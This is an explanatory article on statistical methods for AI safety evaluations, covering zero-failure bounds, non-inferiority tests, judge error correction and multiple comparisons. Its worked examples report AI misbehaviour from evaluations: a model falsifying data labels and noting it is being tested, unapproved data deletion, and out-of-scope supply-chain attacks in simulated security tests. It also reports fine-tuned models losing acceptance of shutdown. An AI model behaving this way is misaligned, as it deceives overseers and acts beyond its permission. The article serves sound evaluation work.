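Safety evaluations often test for very rare failures, and sometimes none occur. The usual standard error formula is then uninformative because it gives zero. Developers also often want to claim that a new version is no less safe than the old one, but an ordinary significance test cannot support that claim.

### What a test without failures can rule out

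If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it completes all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

upper 95% bound = 3 / n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. An evaluator who wants to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 needs 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

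The exact solution is better when there are only a few trials, but the bound it gives is very high. AISI compared seven models on two simulated computer networks in 122 runs, or about nine runs per model and network. If a model never takes some unwanted action in nine runs, its true rate of taking that action could still be as high as 28%.

The rule also assumes independent trials. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 30 scenarios 1,000 times and sees no failures, but the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario. The 30,000 runs then provide only 30 independent observations, so the upper bound on the failure rate in new scenarios is nearly 10%.

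OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the falsification rate in the control condition is 0.015%. However, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of the samples from Apollo's tests, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, both for this reason and because Apollo had only three days for testing. More runs of the same task would lower the upper bound but would not remove this doubt.

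### Comparing two small counts

Suppose the old version of a model fails in 0 of 300 trials and the new version fails in 5 of 300. If both were equally likely to fail, each failure would have an even chance of coming from either version. The chance that all five come from the same version is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, and Fisher's exact test gives nearly the same p-value. The ordinary z-test gives 0.024, but it treats the old version's failure rate as known to be exactly zero. The mid-p variant of the exact test, which is less cautious, gives 0.03. Overall, this is borderline evidence of a difference.

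The number of trials hardly matters in this calculation. A split of 5 to 0 in 30,000 trials per version would give the same p-value, although the difference in rates would be a hundred times smaller. When failures are rare and both versions have the same number of trials, the z-score depends only on the two counts, a and b:

z ≈ (a − b) / √(a + b)

A large evaluation can therefore still provide little evidence. Kaplan calculates that detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The power formula for two separate samples gives

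n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,050

At that size, the evaluator can expect about 16 failures from one version and 36 from the other. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between replies to the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of replies needed to about 12,000. He adds that one published evaluation of models fine-tuned on harmful data uses only eight questions. It therefore has eight independent observations, however many replies it collects, so he considers most results for a single model and a single change too imprecise to interpret.

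OpenAI had enough data for such a comparison. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of its coding agent and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next turn in a simulation. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. If the tasks are independent, the z-score for the difference is 39/√107, or 3.8. Both models were given the same tasks, and the z-score would be larger if both were flagged on any of them. OpenAI reports 53% fewer flags for Astra, and a 95% interval for that reduction is about 30% to 69%.

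### Why "no significant increase" is weak reassurance

The same system card reports that Astra generally handled disallowed requests with images better than Sol, and that its regression in the "hate" category "is not statistically significant". Readers cannot tell from that statement how large a regression would be consistent with the data.

A small test can fail to rule out an alarming increase in failures. If an old version fails on 2 of 100 prompts and a new one on 6 of another 100, the failure rate has tripled, but p is about 0.28. The upper bound on the increase is about 8.5 percentage points. Reporting only "no significant increase in failures" would be accurate, but it would omit that the result is compatible with a serious loss of safety.

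Using non-significance as the criterion also rewards poor testing, because an unsafe version is more likely to pass when the developer uses fewer prompts. A non-inferiority test instead requires the developer to show that any increase in the failure rate is smaller than a stated amount, which a small test will usually fail to show.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test has four steps:

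1. Before seeing the data, choose the non-inferiority margin M, which is the largest increase in the failure rate that would still be acceptable.
2. Measure both versions and calculate the difference d (new minus old) and its SE.
3. Calculate the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase, d + 1.645 × SE.
4. If the bound is below M, conclude that the increase is smaller than M. Otherwise the test has failed to show this, though it has not shown that the new version is worse.

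The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an increase matters. If the true increase is M or more, the new version passes at most about 5% of the time.

Suppose the old version fails on 2.0% of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 2.4% of another 1,000. The SE of the difference is

√(0.020 × 0.980/1,000 + 0.024 × 0.976/1,000) = 0.66 points

and the upper bound is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.66, or about 1.5 points. The new version passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1. The conventional test gives a p-value of 0.54 in both cases. With the same failure rates and other sample sizes, the results would be as follows.

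| Prompts per version | p-value for a difference | Upper bound on the increase (points) | Margin of 2 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.76 | 2.6 | fails | fails |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 1.5 | passes | fails |
| 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.7 | passes | passes |
| 50,000 | below 0.001 | 0.6 | passes | passes |

In the smallest test, the new version fails both margins even though the difference is far from significant. In the largest test, it passes both margins but is significantly worse. Both findings from the largest test can be true because the evidence shows that the failure rate has risen, but by less than one percentage point.

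Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the uncertainty here too. If 16 prompts made both versions fail, the versions would disagree on only 12 of the 1,000 prompts. The paired SE would then be 0.35 points, and the upper bound would fall to just under 1 point.

An equivalence test checks whether the true difference lies between −M and +M. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit, and both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. In the example with 1,000 prompts per version, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.5 points, so the versions are equivalent within 2 points. Non-inferiority is enough for a claim that a version is no less safe, but equivalence suits a claim that behaviour has not changed, since a lower refusal rate can matter as much as a higher one.

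For a non-inferiority test with 80% power and separate prompts, the number needed per version is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (M − δ)²

where δ is the true increase. If both versions really fail 2% of the time, a margin of 1 point takes about 2,400 prompts per version. If the new version's true rate is 2.4%, the same margin takes about 7,400. Developers therefore pay a price for even an acceptable loss of safety, since they need three times as much testing to show that it is acceptable.

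### Who sets the margin, and when

Choosing a margin requires a judgement about how much additional harm is tolerable, which cannot be derived from statistics. A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in a wide margin, so the result is more credible if a regulator or customer sets the margin, or if it comes from a published safety policy. A dated record of the margin from before the test also makes the result more credible, because an evaluator who has already seen an upper bound of 1.5 can find reasons to choose a margin of 2.

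The size of the margin should depend on the old failure rate and the severity of the failure. When the old rate is 2%, a margin of 2 percentage points allows the rate to double. The same margin would be useless for the serious flags in OpenAI's simulation, which occurred in about 0.1% of Sol's turns. For rare and severe failures, a limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old one is often more sensible, though it is harder to meet. In the example with 1,000 prompts per version, this ratio was 1.2, with an upper bound of about 1.96, so the data barely rule out a doubling.

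The choice of reference version also matters. If each new version only has to be non-inferior to its immediate predecessor, with a margin of 1 point, the failure rate could rise by almost 10 points over ten releases without any release exceeding the margin. Comparing every release with the same fixed version prevents this.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval, so that readers can compare it with their own margin instead of relying on a single verdict. His reference value is ±5 points. He treated this as "no effect" when planning the experiments, but acknowledges that he did not fix it before taking the measurements.

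### Detecting a change of known size

Kaplan tested whether fine-tuning, or further training, makes a model less safe on questions unrelated to that training. He used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. He gave them 60 questions, each in six paraphrases, and 35 harmful requests. Thirty of the questions tested for self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources or powers that its task does not require. The other 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third model classified each reply as aligned or not.

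In a null test, each version of a model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval, computed by resampling whole questions, excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions and conditions tested, the number expected by chance.

To create changes with a known cause, Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 medical questions. A chosen share of the answers, from 1% to 100%, were subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. He compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers. This controls for the side effect that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when all the training answers are correct. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest.

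| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Kaplan detected no change in the models with reasoning on until 90% of the training answers were harmful. The equivalence bounds show how large a change he could have missed. For the version with 75% harmful answers and reasoning on, the 90% interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is ±2.9. Repeating the fine-tuning from a different random starting point gave a bound of ±4.3. For the version with 25% harmful answers and reasoning off, the change of −4.7 points was also non-significant, but the bound is ±9.2, and Kaplan concludes only that he detected no change.

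The smaller bounds are somewhat optimistic because the intervals do not include variation between servers. Kaplan ran these versions on different servers from the reference version, and readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Adding 3 points to ±2.9 would put the result outside his ±5 range.

An average over many kinds of behaviour can also hide a change. In a preliminary run on seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the overall score by a non-significant 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), but the score for one dimension, self-interest, worsened by about 18 points. He wrote new questions for the main study, where the equivalent change was 12 points. Regression to the mean could explain the smaller change.

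### Was the effect of reasoning tested?

The study's main finding is that reasoning prevents most of the change from appearing in Qwen's answers. This claim compares two differences, but Kaplan gives separate intervals for the two settings and no interval or test for the contrast between them.

The published intervals are enough to check it. At 75% harmful, the change was −30.4 points with reasoning off (95% interval −39.7 to −21.2) and −1.2 with it on (−3.2 to +1.4). These changes differ by 29.2 points. The SE of this difference is about 4.9 if the errors are independent and cannot exceed 5.9, the sum of the two SEs. Even in the worst case, the difference is about five SEs from zero, so reasoning clearly makes a difference at 75%. Variation of 3 points between servers would not alter this conclusion. At 25% harmful, the changes differ by 4.7 points with an SE of about 3.1 (p ≈ 0.14), so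 whether reasoning hides anything there remains open.

The size of the contrast also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. The reference version gave aligned answers 97% of the time with reasoning on and 88% with reasoning off. At 100% harmful, fine-tuning lowered these rates by 12 points with reasoning on and 43 with it off. The odds of a misaligned answer rose by factors of about 5 and 9, which are much closer together. At 75% harmful, the factors are about 1.4 and 5, so the contrast is substantial on either scale.

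In one exploratory experiment, Kaplan did compare conditions directly. He replaced the model's reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, such as repeated dots. The model's own reasoning hid clearly more of the change in self-interest than the filler did. The interval for the difference between filler and no reasoning excluded zero in only one of four comparisons, so he describes the effect of filler as uncertain.

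The version trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off, compared with 2% with reasoning on. On a measure of power-seeking, its internal activations had moved 71% of the way to those of the version trained only on harmful answers. The equivalence bound of ±2.9 points therefore applies to only one configuration. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning on and off.

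### GPT-6 Astra outside the scope of a test

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulated security tests more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block such activity, and the tests involved no live systems.

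The article does not give the number of runs or scenarios. If Astra and Sol had equally many runs, the smallest counts that fit both percentages are 14 and 3 out of 48. These counts are inferred, and 28 and 6 out of 96 would fit equally well. With 48 independent runs each, the difference of 22.9 points would have a standard error of 7.4 points, which puts it about three standard errors from zero.

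With a design effect of 4, however, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and p would be about 0.12. Eight runs in each of six scenarios, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, would produce that design effect. If both models faced the same scenarios, pairing results by scenario could recover some of the lost precision.

The result for GPT-5.5 does not show that it is safer than Sol. With no attacks in 48 runs, the upper bound on its attack rate would be about 6%, almost the same as Sol's observed rate. Comparing Sol's 3 attacks with GPT-5.5's 0 would give a p-value of 0.24.

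OpenAI's system card reports counts from an earlier AISI test. Astra acted outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly excluded it. The difference is more than seven SEs from zero if the samples are independent, and it would still be clearly significant with a design effect of 4. The wording of the task changed Astra's rate by a factor of about 30, so a comparison between models is valid only for the instructions that both received.

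Two features of the later test also make its results harder to interpret. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Help Net Security reports that the other two models never asked, so only Astra received these replies. AISI's main reservation is that a model may act differently when it notices that it is in a simulation. If Astra noticed this more often than Sol did, that could explain part of the difference in their attack rates.

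### When a judge's errors cancel

Counts of rare failures often come from an LLM judge. Suppose the judge flags a share t of the real failures (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable answers (its false positive rate). If the true failure rate is R, the judge will on average report a rate of

f + (t − f) × R

When t and f are the same for both models, the difference between their reported rates is (t − f) times the true difference, so two equally safe models still look equally safe. Kaplan relies on this when he argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it tests, as long as its blind spots are the same before and after a change. He acknowledges that a change entirely within those blind spots would go undetected.

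His null test supports this argument less than he suggests. Two samples from one model are subject to the same error rates, so the test cannot show that those rates stay the same when fine-tuning changes how a model writes.

A judge that errs at the same rates on both models still distorts a non-inferiority test, because its errors shrink the measured difference but leave the margin unchanged. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognised 77% of known harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. With such a judge, a true increase of 1.2 percentage points in harmful answers would appear as 0.9 and could pass a margin of 1 point in a large enough test. The evaluator therefore has to multiply the margin by t − f, the share of harmful answers the judge flags minus the share of correct answers it flags, which here reduces the margin to 0.77 points.

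If failures are rare and the judge's error rates differ between the models, false positives are a greater danger than missed failures, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and could be wrongly flagged. Suppose two versions both fail 2% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the failures in each. If it wrongly flags 2% of the old version's acceptable answers and 3% of the new version's, the measured failure rates will be 3.8% and 4.7%. With 10,000 answers per version, that difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). This could happen if the new version explains its refusals at greater length and the judge sometimes mistakes the explanation for help.

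OpenAI's system card reports that a model monitoring for misbehaviour scored higher on Astra than on Sol in coding tasks designed to tempt models to cheat. OpenAI found that the monitor had wrongly rated some of Sol's honest attempts as suspicious, for example because Sol had tried a shortcut and then removed it. OpenAI concluded that the higher score did not mean Astra's misbehaviour was easier to detect.

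People can correct false positives by reading every flagged answer, which is feasible for the 107 flags in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Missed failures are harder to find. If reviewers read 3,000 of Astra's roughly 54,000 unflagged turns and found no failure, the failure rate among unflagged turns could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three. That would be about 54 missed failures, compared with the 34 that the monitor flagged.

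### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for a judge's errors when the aim is to certify that one model's failure rate is below a tolerance α. As in a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the model is not safe enough. People label a small sample of answers, and the judge labels the same sample and a much larger one. The small sample provides estimates of t and f, which convert the tolerance into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit:

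α′ = f + (t − f) × α

Because t and f are themselves uncertain, the model has to score below a stricter cut-off:

cut-off = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² × t(1 − t)/n_1 + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/n_0 ]

Here n_J is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of real failures and acceptable answers in the human-labelled sample. The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the large sample, uncertainty in t, and uncertainty in f.

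Suppose the tolerance is a 5% failure rate. People label 500 answers and find 10 failures. The judge catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 5 of the 490 acceptable answers. The tolerance then converts to a judge flag rate of 5.5%. If the judge labels another 10,000 answers, the cut-off for its flag rate is about 4.4%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.7%. A test based only on the 500 human labels would require an observed failure rate below about 3.4%, so the 10,000 judge labels make certification only slightly easier. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from t, the share of failures the judge catches, and f, the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. The estimate of t is based on only ten failures.

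Without the correction, a developer could certify a model whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance. If the true failure rate is 6%, a judge that misses 23% of failures and has no false positives, like Kaplan's medical classifier, would give a measured rate of 4.6%.

Feng and colleagues prove that the judge's labels give more power than human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. For rare failures, their formula implies that a judge that catches 90% of failures helps only if its false positive rate is below about 3% for a tolerance of 5%, and below about 0.7% for a tolerance of 1%, even with unlimited judge labels. They illustrate the method with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

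Prediction-powered inference also combines human and judge labels, without modelling the judge's errors explicitly. Feng's team found that versions of it had more power than their own test, but they prefer explicit error rates because these help an evaluator choose a judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a few reliable labels and many cheap ones to estimate the failure rate itself, with a form of maximum likelihood.

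To compare two models in this way, an evaluator needs human labels for both, since the judge's error rates may differ between them. If J is the rate that the judge reports for a model, the corrected rate is

(J − f) / (t − f)

with that model's own t and f. The difference between the two corrected rates then includes the uncertainty in all four error rates. At a failure rate of 2%, labelling 1,000 answers from each model yields only about 20 real failures per model from which to estimate t.

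## Comparing many models and subgroups at once

Most evaluations cover more than two models. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six models give 15 comparisons, and repeating these within each of ten subgroups gives 150. Ten subgroups form 45 pairs, so testing whether the gap between any two subgroups differs between any two models takes 15 × 45, or 675, comparisons. At the 5% level, 150 tests of identical models would produce 7.5 "significant" differences on average.

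The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. For m independent tests at the 5% level, with no true differences, it is 1 − 0.95^m, or 54% for 15 tests. Comparisons among the same models are not independent, because a lucky score for model A affects every pair that includes A, and this lowers the rate somewhat. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulated evaluations, compared with 26% for six independent tests. With six equal models, the rate is about 37%. Comparing those six models separately in ten subgroups, each with its own prompts, raises it to 99%.

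### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 15 pairs, a difference is significant only if p is below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 2.94. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction lowered the family-wise error rate from 19.2% to 4.2%. The correction does not require independent tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Strong correlation between the tests only makes it stricter than it needs to be. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, incorrectly write that it implicitly assumes independence.

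Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that m₀ of the true differences are zero. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m₀ comparisons remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%.

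The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and declares that comparison and all those with smaller p-values significant. The original proof assumed independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependence.

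Suppose an evaluator tests model A's refusal gap for six groups against neutral prompts and gets these p-values:

| p | Holm threshold | Significant (Holm) | Holm-adjusted p | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant (Benjamini–Hochberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | yes | 0.006 | 0.0083 | yes |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | yes | 0.045 | 0.0167 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.048 | 0.0250 | yes |
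| 0.020 | 0.0167 | no | 0.060 | 0.0333 | yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | no | 0.090 | 0.0417 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.0500 | no | 0.40 | 0.0500 | no |

Five gaps would be significant without correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, three with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm's adjusted p-value is the p-value multiplied by the number of comparisons remaining, and readers can compare it directly with 0.05. The third group's gap is significant under Holm and the fourth's is not, but this is not evidence that the two gaps differ.

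Holm's procedure suits a short list of claims where even one false claim could do serious harm, such as a statement in a release report that a model is biased against a particular group. False-discovery control suits screening, where an evaluator checks hundreds of combinations and will retest the ones that stand out. Bonferroni still has the advantage of giving confidence intervals easily, by multiplying the standard error by 2.94 instead of 1.96 for 15 comparisons. Tukey's test is slightly less strict for comparing all pairs of models tested on the same independent questions, with a multiplier of 2.85 for six models. However, Mandujano Reyes notes that its guarantee is only approximate for clustered or unbalanced data.

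Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more data, but the amount grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. For 80% power with a Bonferroni correction, 15 comparisons need about 1.8 times as many questions as a single comparison, and 150 need 2.5 times as many. Detecting the 3-point difference between models A and B, which takes 600 shared prompts as a single comparison, would take about 1,090 if that were one of 15 pairs.

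The analyst also has to decide which tests form a family. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) compares four models on ten metrics, applies Holm's procedure to the six pairs within each metric, and finds 12 of the 60 comparisons significant. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5% for each metric, but the chance across ten independent metrics could reach 40%. That is acceptable if the researchers use each metric to answer a separate question, but not if they then highlight whichever metric showed a difference. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of their code, states its families, such as the 78 pairs of models on one metric. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adjusts its 299 tests, one for each combination of model and language, by both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, so readers can choose between them.

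### Leaderboards after correction

Mandujano Reyes also analysed real answers from six small open models to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. In uncorrected paired tests, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and 3 of those remained significant under both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. The paired SE was about 1.28 points, so a lead had to be about 2.5 points to be significant without correction and 3.8 with Bonferroni. Models next to each other in the ranking were at most 1.6 points apart.

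The extra precision from pairing matters more when the significance threshold is stricter. Unpaired tests also found 5 significant pairs before correction, but the published scores and SEs imply that only one would have remained significant after Bonferroni correction without pairing.

Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with an omnibus test, a single test of whether the models differ at all. For these data it gave p = 0.0005 when the analysis accounted for which question each answer belonged to, and p = 0.013 otherwise. An omnibus test can't identify which models differ, so the pairwise comparisons still need a correction. Holm's guarantee holds whether or not an omnibus test comes first.

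Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models in Meta's Llama 3 report. Only aggregate scores were available, so the tests had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

| Higher score | Lower score | Gap (points) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
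| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

The unadjusted p-values are about 0.02 to 0.03, so each gap would have been significant if tested alone. The adjusted values are identical because Holm's procedure never gives a comparison a lower adjusted value than one with a smaller unadjusted p-value. The other 33 pairs were clearly different, so including them did not make the correction stricter for these three. Correcting only for the eight neighbouring pairs would have given the same 0.065. A Bonferroni correction would have raised the smallest of the three p-values to about 0.17 with eight comparisons and 0.78 with 36.

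Chandrahas describes three unresolved gaps as an upper limit, since a paired test could only reduce the number. The true number may well be zero, because a correlation of only about 0.1 between two models' marks would have made all three gaps significant, and the SEs that Mandujano Reyes reports imply a correlation of about 0.4. The reanalysis therefore shows the drawback of not publishing item-level results more clearly than it shows that these models are tied.

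Tests based on random shuffling need enough shuffles for a result to remain significant after correction. Chandrahas's other five gaps all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 0.0001, about the smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value would have been about 0.002, and none of the 36 pairs could have been significant after correction.

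*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tests nine models on about 160 accounting tasks and, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds significant differences between 34 of the 36 pairs. The other two pairs are neighbours in the ranking, 1.2 and 1.9 points apart. Three more neighbouring pairs, 3.7 or 3.8 points apart, are only narrowly significant. The paper concludes that the order is reliable except at the two unresolved boundaries, but the procedure is a weak check on close pairs. Once the 31 clearest differences have passed, the thresholds for the other five lie between 0.044 and 0.05, barely stricter than an uncorrected 0.05. If all five differences were zero, the chance of declaring at least one significant would be roughly 20%. Holm's procedure would have required the smallest of their p-values to be 0.01 or less.

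Leaderboards can also report ties. *PerfArena* calls models "tied leaders" if no other model beats them significantly. One of its competitions has only ten problems, and *PerfArena* warns that the tests there have little power, so a long list of tied leaders may only mean that the evaluation was small.

### The largest gap among many groups

A report that gives refusal rates for 20 languages usually mentions the highest and the lowest. Because the evaluator chose these two languages after seeing the results, the gap between them is biased upwards. The next table shows how large that gap would be if the true refusal rate were the same for every group. It assumes independent prompts and gives the gap in SEs of one group's rate and in percentage points. The figures in points are for a true refusal rate of 12% and 100 prompts per group, which give an SE of 3.25 points.

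| Groups | Expected largest gap (SEs) | Expected largest gap (points) | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 12.1 | 16.3 |

A gap of 9 points between two groups chosen in advance would be significant. But among 20 groups with no true differences, the expected largest gap between any two is 12 points, and an ordinary test of that gap would give a p-value of 0.008.

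The evaluator can compare the observed gap with the last column, or shuffle the group labels many times, record the largest gap each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed one. If every template appears in every group, the evaluator should shuffle labels within each template. Either method tests whether the groups differ, but the estimate of the gap remains too large. For an unbiased estimate, the evaluator again has to use separate data for choosing the groups and measuring the gap, either by splitting the prompts in half or by collecting fresh prompts for the groups that stood out.

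Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries of unequal performance are all biased upward, including the largest gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, and the average distance from the mean. The bias grew as they split 5,000 simulated people into a larger number of equal-sized groups. An audit could therefore report more unfairness across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if a model's true performance varied equally across both.

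The bias of one summary, the variance between groups, has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average of the groups' squared SEs

Subtracting the average squared SE therefore gives a fair estimate of the true variance. Calculating an interval for it is harder, because a bootstrap adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise already in the observed rates. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 100 equally accurate groups. The 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, even after they subtracted the noise once. Their "double-corrected" interval, which allows for both rounds of noise, contained it more than 99% of the time.

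Lum and colleagues then tested a program that uses US census data to predict who has a high income. Without the correction, the share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to vary between races and between age groups, with intervals that excluded zero, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the data. They warn against dropping such groups, because the audit would then leave out people who may already be marginalised.

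### Estimating everything in one regression

Instead of testing each pair separately, an evaluator can fit a single mixed model to all the answers. For several AI models and subgroups, it could be

log-odds of refusal = overall level + model + subgroup + (model × subgroup) + item

The item term represents a prompt's tendency to draw refusals from every model, so it serves the same purpose as pairing. The combined term, called the interaction, allows each model to have its own gaps. If the prompts come from templates or the models answer each prompt several times, the regression needs further terms to account for this.

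The analyst treats each term as either a fixed effect or a random effect. The regression estimates fixed effects independently of each other. Random effects are draws from a common, usually normal, distribution whose spread the regression estimates. A regression with random effects at several nested levels is called hierarchical or multilevel.

Leaving out the random effect for questions can lose the precision gained by testing every model on the same questions. Mandujano Reyes first fitted the MMLU-Pro data with a random effect for each question's subject but none for the question itself. The SE of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. A subject's difficulty shifts every model's score equally, so it cancels in the comparison, but the difficulty of individual questions stayed in the error term, where it was treated as independent for each model. Adding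 a random effect for questions reduced the SE to 1.30 points, almost the same as in the paired tests. Two of the three pairs that had differed significantly after Bonferroni correction did so again. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so whether that difference counts as significant depends on which of two sound methods the analyst uses.

### How pooling moves a noisy estimate

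Random effects pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, and they pull noisy estimates furthest. This is called partial pooling or shrinkage. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is

average + w × (observed rate − average), where w = T / (T + SE²)

and T is the true variance between groups.

Suppose model A answers 100 prompts in each of ten languages. Its average refusal rate is 12%, the ten observed rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its rate in Swahili is 20%. The observed variance is 16 and the squared SE of one rate is 10.6, so T is about 5.4, and w is 5.4/16, or 0.34. The pooled estimate for Swahili is

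12 + 0.34 × 8 = 14.7%

About two thirds of the apparent excess disappears. The 95% interval also shifts from 13.6%–26.4% to about 11%–18%, so it now includes the average. If the 20% had come from 1,000 Swahili prompts, w would be 0.84 and the estimate would be 18.7%.

This calculation treats T as known, but ten languages give only a rough estimate of it. An overall test of whether the ten rates differ gives a p-value of about 0.14, so T could be zero, in which case the best estimate for Swahili would be 12%. T could also be much larger than 5.4, which would move the estimate back towards 20%. Bayesian versions of the method average over the plausible values of T instead of choosing one.

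Pooling also assumes that the analyst had no reason, before seeing the results, to expect any particular group to differ from the rest. That would be doubtful if nine of the languages were widely spoken European ones and the tenth was Somali, because the four models that Dahir tested refused far fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English. The analyst can add a term for a known difference, such as the amount of training text in each language, and each estimate is then pulled towards the value predicted from that term. Assuming a normal distribution also makes a single extreme group look less plausible than it may be.

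### Mixed models on AI benchmarks

In the NIST report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On both simulated and real data, the mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages over several runs but had narrower intervals. According to NIST's summary, the narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check.

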